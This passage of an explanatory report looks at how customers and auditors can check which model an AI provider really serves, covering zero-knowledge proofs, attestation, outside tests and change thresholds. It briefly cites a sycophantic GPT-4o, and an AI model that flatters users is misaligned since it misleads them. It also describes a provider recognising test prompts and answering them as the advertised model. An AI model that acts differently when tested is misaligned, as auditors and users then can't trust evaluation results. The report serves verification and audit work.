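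### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that those weights produce this output from this prompt, which anyone can check without seeing the weights. Like attestation, this shows that the weights are the same as before, but identifying the model still requires someone who knows which model the commitment belongs to.

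Such proofs are still far too slow for a provider to prove every reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A reply of 2,000 tokens takes about 2,000 passes, so the proof would take more than 18 days. Proof systems have become much faster since then. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient system by late 2026 had a proving time per GPU of about 71 to 93 times the time a server with eight GPUs needs to read the prompt.

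These systems also have a rounding problem that faster hardware won't solve. They prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic, because floating-point arithmetic doesn't suit the proofs. The provider's server rounds differently, so on long texts or when two tokens are nearly tied, it may pick a different token from the version in the proof. When that happens, an honest provider can't produce a valid proof for its own reply.

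### Providers that recognise the test

The argument for evidence from providers, despite its drawbacks, is that outside tests can't prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to deceive. Outside testers see only the answers to their own questions. If a provider recognises those questions and answers them as the advertised model would, the answers follow the same distribution whether or not ordinary users get that model. The total variation distance between the two cases is then zero, so no test can do better than guessing, however many questions of the same kind it includes.

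Ristea and Mavroudis reach the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues tried several outside tests on substituted models and also found none that works reliably against a determined provider.

Evidence that comes with every reply is harder to get around because the checker can choose what to check afterwards. In *INTELLECT-2*, people who contribute computers don't know which batches will be checked, and they lose their reward if a batch fails. The checker also doesn't need to check many replies. If one reply in a hundred is false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false reply.

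However, customers can get this evidence only from providers that agree to supply it, and a dishonest provider has a strong reason to refuse. Outside tests need no permission and already work on any endpoint that accepts a prompt. They also suit the more common case, in which a provider changes something by mistake or during routine maintenance and doesn't try to hide it from testers. The faults in Claude in 2025 and the sycophantic GPT-4o are examples. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend attestation for regulators and auditors, and outside monitoring for researchers who want to know whether a result still applies. They also suggest that testers publish only some of their prompts and keep changing the rest, so that if a provider treated the public prompts specially, the results from the two sets would differ.

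### Deciding which changes matter

Even perfect evidence of a change doesn't show whether the change is important. Any edit to a provider's server code changes the code's hash, and correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes it as completely as disabling a safety filter. In August 2025, attestation reports would have registered the new sampling code that led to faults in Claude, but they would also have registered every harmless software update before it.

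Anyone setting the threshold for a method that tolerates some noise has to make the same decision. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision, but with Hugging Face's inference software instead of the software used for the reference. Its average gap from the reference was 0.06, larger than the 0.05 for a copy with 4-bit weights. Accepting this gap as normal variation would have made the test much less sensitive. They left these runs out of the accepted set and say that users can decide whether such a difference counts as noise.

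An auditor who relies on hashes could approve a list in advance, so that customers get no alarm when a provider moves between approved versions. But someone has to examine each new version before its hash goes on the list. For a security patch to the server, reading the code may be enough. For new weights, the auditor has to question the model again and judge its answers.
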